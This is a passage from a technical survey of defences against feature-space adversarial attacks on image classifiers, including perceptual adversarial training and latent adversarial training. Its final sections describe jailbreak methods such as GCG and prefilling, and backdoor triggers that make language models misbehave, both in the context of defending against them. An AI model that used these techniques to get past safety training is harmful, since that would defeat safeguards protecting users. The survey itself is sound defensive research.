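Brau and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz theorem also works for distances that aren't measured in pixels, and cite certificates for text that measure distance in edits. The theorem can also be applied to the head f alone. If f stretches distances by at most L_f, the label of an image with margin m can't change while its features move by less than m/(√2 · L_f), however far the pixels move. If no layer after the cut stretches distances, an image with a margin of 0.5 has no generalised adversarial example within a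 feature distance of 0.354 at that layer.

This guarantee doesn't cover the original versions of the style attack or D2B, because both limited the activations of a separate network. The guarantee also proves only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct for every image with similar features.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) avoids the mismatch between networks by building the classifier on the same features that define the limit. It uses a form of LPIPS, the measure of visual difference that Pan and colleagues penalised in their attack. The LPIPS network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest prototype, a learned point in the same space. Suppose a picture is at (1, 0), the nearest cat prototype is at (0, 0) and the only dog prototype is at (4, 0). The boundary is halfway between the prototypes,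 where the first coordinate is 2, so any picture less than 1 away from the original in this space is still classified as "cat", however much its pixels differ.

The guarantee is only as meaningful as the LPIPS distance, and the LPIPS network can itself be sensitive to small pixel changes. A perturbation that nobody can see may therefore move a picture outside the certified radius. *LipSim* (2023) addresses this weakness with a perceptual measure built on a Lipschitz network. It proves that a small perturbation can change the measured distance only slightly, but it again defines "small" by ℓ₂ distance in pixels.

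## Training against feature-space attacks

Shen and colleagues wanted D to remove small feature changes before they reached f. A trainer can instead look for changes that cause errors and adjust the weights until the network classifies the altered inputs correctly. This is ordinary adversarial training with the attack moved into feature space. It adds no rounding step that would block the gradient, so standard attacks are a fairer test of the result. Researchers have measured far less robustness this way than Shen and colleagues reported for D.

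### Training on style attacks

*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* includes a small trial on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained one ResNet-18 on images from PGD, another on images from their own style attack, and a third on images from an attack that changes colour and texture. They then attacked each network with all three methods and with random colour shifts across the whole image, using 1,000 test images. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

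| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Style attack | Random colour shifts | Colour and texture | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 100% | 62.2% | 100% | 99.6% |
| PGD | 78.1% | 94.0% | 65.1% | 78.8% | 44.2% |
| Colour and texture | 76.9% | 95.7% | 69.9% | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| Style attack | 82.4% | 73.3% | 48.3% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

PGD training lowered the success rate of PGD by 55 percentage points, of the colour-and-texture attack by 21, and of the style attack by only 6. It had no effect on the success rate of random colour shifts. Training against the style attack lowered that attack's success rate by 27 points and that of the colour shifts by 14, but the style attack still fooled the network on 73% of images.

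The comparison was somewhat unfair to style training. PGD was tested with a limit of 4/255, half its limit in training, whereas the style attack was tested with 2,000 steps, up from 400 in training. The style-trained network also went through the training data only 25 times, compared with 100 for the others, because the attack takes so much computation. More attack steps during training would probably not have helped much. Increasing them from 50 to 200 lowered the attack's success rate from 83.2% to 73.7%, but 400 steps lowered it only to 73.3%. A deeper network lowered it to 66.4%.

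The researchers suggest that each attack explores a different space and that training protects mainly the space it covers. The style attack moves some pixels much further than PGD training does, which fits this explanation. But the style attack can adjust only whole channels, while PGD can change each pixel value separately, so a network can learn to ignore a change of colour tone and stay sensitive to fine noise. Training on colour and texture still lowered PGD's success rate by 37 points, perhaps because changes in texture include fine patterns similar to PGD's.

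### Training within a perceptual distance

A limit that covers many kinds of change at once might avoid this problem. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, set such a limit with LPIPS, the measure of visual difference that compares two images' activations in a trained network. At each position in a layer, LPIPS scales the list of channel activations to length 1, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). It then divides by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate, and joins the lists from several layers into one long list φ(x). The distance between two images is

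‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

For a layer with a single position, activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8) are at distance zero, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) are 0.28 apart. The original LPIPS also weights the channels to match human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out.

This is a feature-bounded attack, with φ as the feature map. Laidlaw and colleagues call it self-bounded if φ comes from the classifier itself and externally bounded if φ comes from another network. In the self-bounded case, a misclassified image within the limit is a generalised adversarial example, provided that people still give it the same label as the original. Because φ includes early layers, the limit excludes most images that match the original only in the late layers, such as the noise-like metamers made by Feather and colleagues.

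Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS against human perception by showing online workers an original and an altered picture for one second each and asking whether the two were the same. Across seven attacks at several strengths, LPIPS distances from AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers.

Their first attack, perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD), chooses each step δ by solving

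maximise g·δ subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ s,

where g is the gradient of the loss at the pixels, J is the Jacobian of φ and s is the step size. The solution points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, which favours directions that barely affect φ. Take the earlier map (10·x₁, 0.01·x₂), and suppose that the loss rises equally fast with both inputs and that a step may move the features by 0.5. The best step raises x₂ by almost exactly 50 and x₁ by only 0.00005. An ordinary gradient step would raise both equally and reach the feature limit at 0.05. For a real network, JᵀJ is too large to invert, so PPGD approximates the solution, then moves the image back inside the LPIPS limit if necessary.

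Their other attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), puts the limit into the objective:

maximise M(x + δ) − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ − η).

M is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the true class's logit. The penalty is zero within the limit η and grows outside it. If the image ends up outside the limit, LPA raises λ and runs again.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) replaces the pixel limit in Mądry and colleagues' formula:

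minimise, over the weights, the average of the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ η.

For speed, perceptual adversarial training approximates the maximum loss with a shorter version of the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) that may exceed the distance limit. The self-bounded version measures distance with the network being trained, so the set of permitted images changes as the network learns. In principle, the network could lower its loss by making its features more sensitive, which would leave fewer images within the limit.

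The next table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly, and the recolouring attack changes colours within a limit. "All four" is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under all of the first four attacks. LPA can change an image by an LPIPS distance of at most 0.5, measured with AlexNet.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ₂, 1 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
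|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

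A network trained with perceptual adversarial training (PAT) was more robust to all four attacks together than one trained on those attacks, although PAT used none of them and took a quarter of the time. It was also more robust to the spatial attack than a network trained on that attack alone, which kept 53.9% accuracy. On 100 ImageNet classes, the best PAT network kept 32.5% accuracy under five attacks together, compared with 12.3% for the best alternative. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain much of this, because the ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ figures come from AutoAttack. However, the AlexNet version of PAT had 15 points lower ordinary accuracy and 20 points lower ℓ∞ robustness than the network trained on ℓ∞ attacks.

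Laidlaw and colleagues explain the broad protection by measuring how far each attack moves an image. When the five attacks were about equally visible, their LPIPS distances were similar but their ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ distances were very different. A single moderate LPIPS limit can therefore cover all five, while a limit on pixel distance would have to be so large that training suffers.

Training against one attack sometimes protects against others. ℓ∞ training raised accuracy under recolouring from 0.4% to 54.5%, but PGD training in the style-attack trial gave no protection against random colour shifts. This is probably because the recolouring attack makes smaller changes, which overlap more with PGD's.

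The LPA column is the closest test of the protection blocking was meant to provide, because LPA limits changes to features rather than pixels. For almost every image, LPA found a version within the perceptual limit that the network misclassified, leaving the best CIFAR-10 network with 9.8% accuracy and the best ImageNet network with 2.4%.

### When the measuring network is fooled

PAT also does not train on some nearly invisible changes, because the LPIPS network is itself sensitive to small pixel changes and can place them outside the distance limit. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) changed each pixel by at most 0.05 to push the LPIPS features as far as possible. The changes were close to invisible, yet nearly all their ImageNet images ended up at an LPIPS distance above 0.5, where Laidlaw and colleagues' results suggest people should see a difference.

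Ghazanfari and colleagues made R-LPIPS, a more robust measure, by adversarially training LPIPS. The training data are human judgements of which of two distorted pictures looks more like an original, and an attacker perturbs one of the distorted pictures at each training step. They then attacked PAT networks with a limit of 0.5 in R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS. Accuracy under PPGD fell from 26.6% to 4.3% for the AlexNet version and from 13.1% to 3.1% for the self-bounded version.

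They conclude that stronger attacks easily break PAT, but a limit of 0.5 may not allow the same amount of change in LPIPS and R-LPIPS. The nearly invisible changes that scored above 0.5 in LPIPS scored far below 0.5 in R-LPIPS, so the R-LPIPS limit probably allows larger changes. A fair comparison would use limits at which people notice the two attacks equally often.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) builds a perceptual measure from the features of adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and reports the best robustness yet for such a measure. The measure could replace LPIPS in PAT, although a robust measure doesn't by itself make the classifier robust. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies which architectures and training choices help against kinds of perturbation not seen in training.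 Its tests cover ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ attacks and common image corruptions, but not style attacks or attacks with a perceptual limit.

### Perturbing the activations themselves

The methods above all produce an image at every training step. Latent adversarial training (LAT) adds the perturbation r directly to the activations at the cut:

minimise, over the weights, the average of the maximum of L(f(T(x) + r), y) over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ η.

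In latent adversarial training (LAT), the trainer runs the image x through the network's earlier layers, T, once, adds a perturbation r to the resulting features, and passes the sum through the remaining layers, f. The backward pass stops at the layer where r was added, and projected gradient descent (PGD) adjusts r for several steps before the trainer updates the weights. LAT needs no decoder because it never has to find an image whose features are T(x) + r.

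An image that produces the perturbed features may not exist. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* and count it as an advantage, because some failures are hard to trigger by searching through inputs but may be easy to trigger in the features. They aim to protect against unforeseen inputs, not against someone who can edit activations.

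LAT trains only on the perturbations it finds, so it provides no guarantee, unlike a proof that covers the whole reachable set. It may also use some of the network's capacity on features that no image produces. To keep r realistic, Casper and colleagues clip the altered activations to the range of values in the current batch. In the earlier example with two ReLU units, clipping would exclude the unreachable point (0.1, −0.1) but not (0.1, 0.1).

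LAT also assumes that T(x) + r should still be labelled y, but nobody can check this without an image. If η is large, LAT may therefore train the network to misclassify real images from other classes.

### Results on images

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, used real attacks to choose η. They ran PGD on the pixels, found the largest change each adversarial image caused in any activation of a layer, and set η for that layer in proportion to the average of these changes. Within these limits, PGD-trained networks were less accurate when the attack started at a hidden layer than when it started at the pixels.

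That comparison overstates the danger from images, because the limit lets the hidden-layer attack move every activation as far as an adversarial image moves the most affected one. If the image moves one activation by 0.5 and thousands of others by 0.05, the hidden-layer attack may be able to move all of them by 0.5. Kumari and colleagues also built an attack that finds a damaging r and then searches for pixels that reproduce it. On CIFAR-10 it was about as strong as PGD, reducing accuracy to 47.46% compared with PGD's 47.41%. It worked best when r was in the first or second of the layers they tried, which suggests that changing pixels can't easily produce the perturbations that deeper layers are vulnerable to.

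LAT nevertheless improved robustness to ordinary pixel attacks. Kumari and colleagues gave a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network two more passes through the training data, using a mixture of pixel and hidden-layer attacks. Accuracy under 100-step PGD was 53.04%, compared with 46.19% when the extra training used only pixel attacks and 46.41% when it added random noise to the hidden layer. Accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, to 87.80%. The gain was 4 to 6 points on three other datasets but under half a point on MNIST. These figures are for the best layer on each dataset and come from PGD alone. The paper predates AutoAttack, which might find more errors.

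*Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) uses feature-space perturbations to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training. It perturbs the features at several layers using the sign of the gradient at each, much as FGSM perturbs pixels.

Casper and colleagues tested whether LAT protects against attacks unlike those in training. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for one pass through ImageNet, then ran 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Some LAT networks were more accurate under these attacks than any pixel-trained network with similar accuracy on unaltered images. LAT's improvement in the area under the curve relating these two accuracies was 68% larger than pixel training's. Fine-tuning made most of the pixel-trained networks less robust to the new attacks.

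Casper and colleagues placed r after the last residual block, where only average pooling and a linear head remain. Apart from the clipping, LAT at this position only requires a wider margin at the last layer. In the earlier example with features (2, 1), the margin is 1, and a perturbation of size 0.5 can lower it to 0.29. But if T's outputs become ten times as large and the head's weights a tenth as large, the same perturbation lowers the margin only to 0.93. This rescaling changes no answers, so LAT's loss can fall without the model becoming more robust to perturbed images. A distance that accounts for each activation's usual range would prevent this. Casper and colleagues tried one and found no clear difference, so rescaling probably doesn't explain their results. They concede that the size of r is hard to interpret and that LAT takes more tuning than pixel training.

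### Results in language models

Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change it slightly by following a gradient. Activations inside a language model are continuous, which makes LAT an attractive substitute. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, direct the perturbation at a particular failure. If ỹ is a harmful reply to the prompt x, they first find the r that

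minimises L(f(T(x) + r), ỹ),

which makes the harmful reply as likely as possible, and then train the model to refuse despite r. They perturb four layers spread evenly through the network, each with its own limit, and only at the positions of the prompt.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the models with real text attacks, so the results show whether robustness to perturbed activations carries over to attacks on the input. On the original Llama-3-8B, GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens that elicits a harmful answer, succeeded 19.7% of the time. Ordinary training on refusals lowered this to 3.9%, and adding perturbations to both the hidden layers and the token embeddings (the model's first activations) lowered it to 0.9%. The success rate of prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, fell from 48.8% to 13.5% with refusal training and to 6.8% with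 the perturbations added. The perturbations also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.6 percentage points relative to refusal training alone. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of perturbing the hidden layers from that of perturbing the embeddings. The researchers also still found prompts by hand that got past the training.

LAT can also weaken a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes a model misbehave, without the trainer knowing the trigger. In one model, replies to prompts with the trigger scored −12.9 on a measure of harmlessness. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to −8.7 and LAT raised it to 2.7. Casper and colleagues' earlier, undirected version was less reliable. On one dataset it removed backdoors better than training on perturbed embeddings, but on another it did worse, and some settings strengthened the backdoor.

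These experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Much of the later work concerns training efficiency or new uses. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) replaces the search for the perturbation r with random noise and needs only 20 training steps. Its safety benchmark also perturbs activations at random, so a good score is weak evidence of resistance to text attacks. In Kumari and colleagues' image networks, random noise had almost no effect. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) perturbs a model towards agreeing with undesirable statements about personality, then trains it to disagree.

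*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes both the defence and the attack in LAT more efficient. It trains small corrections to the activations instead of all the weights, and attacks a reduced copy of the model that keeps only the most important neurons. It finds that the corrections should not be applied in the very late layers, possibly because too few layers remain to act on them.
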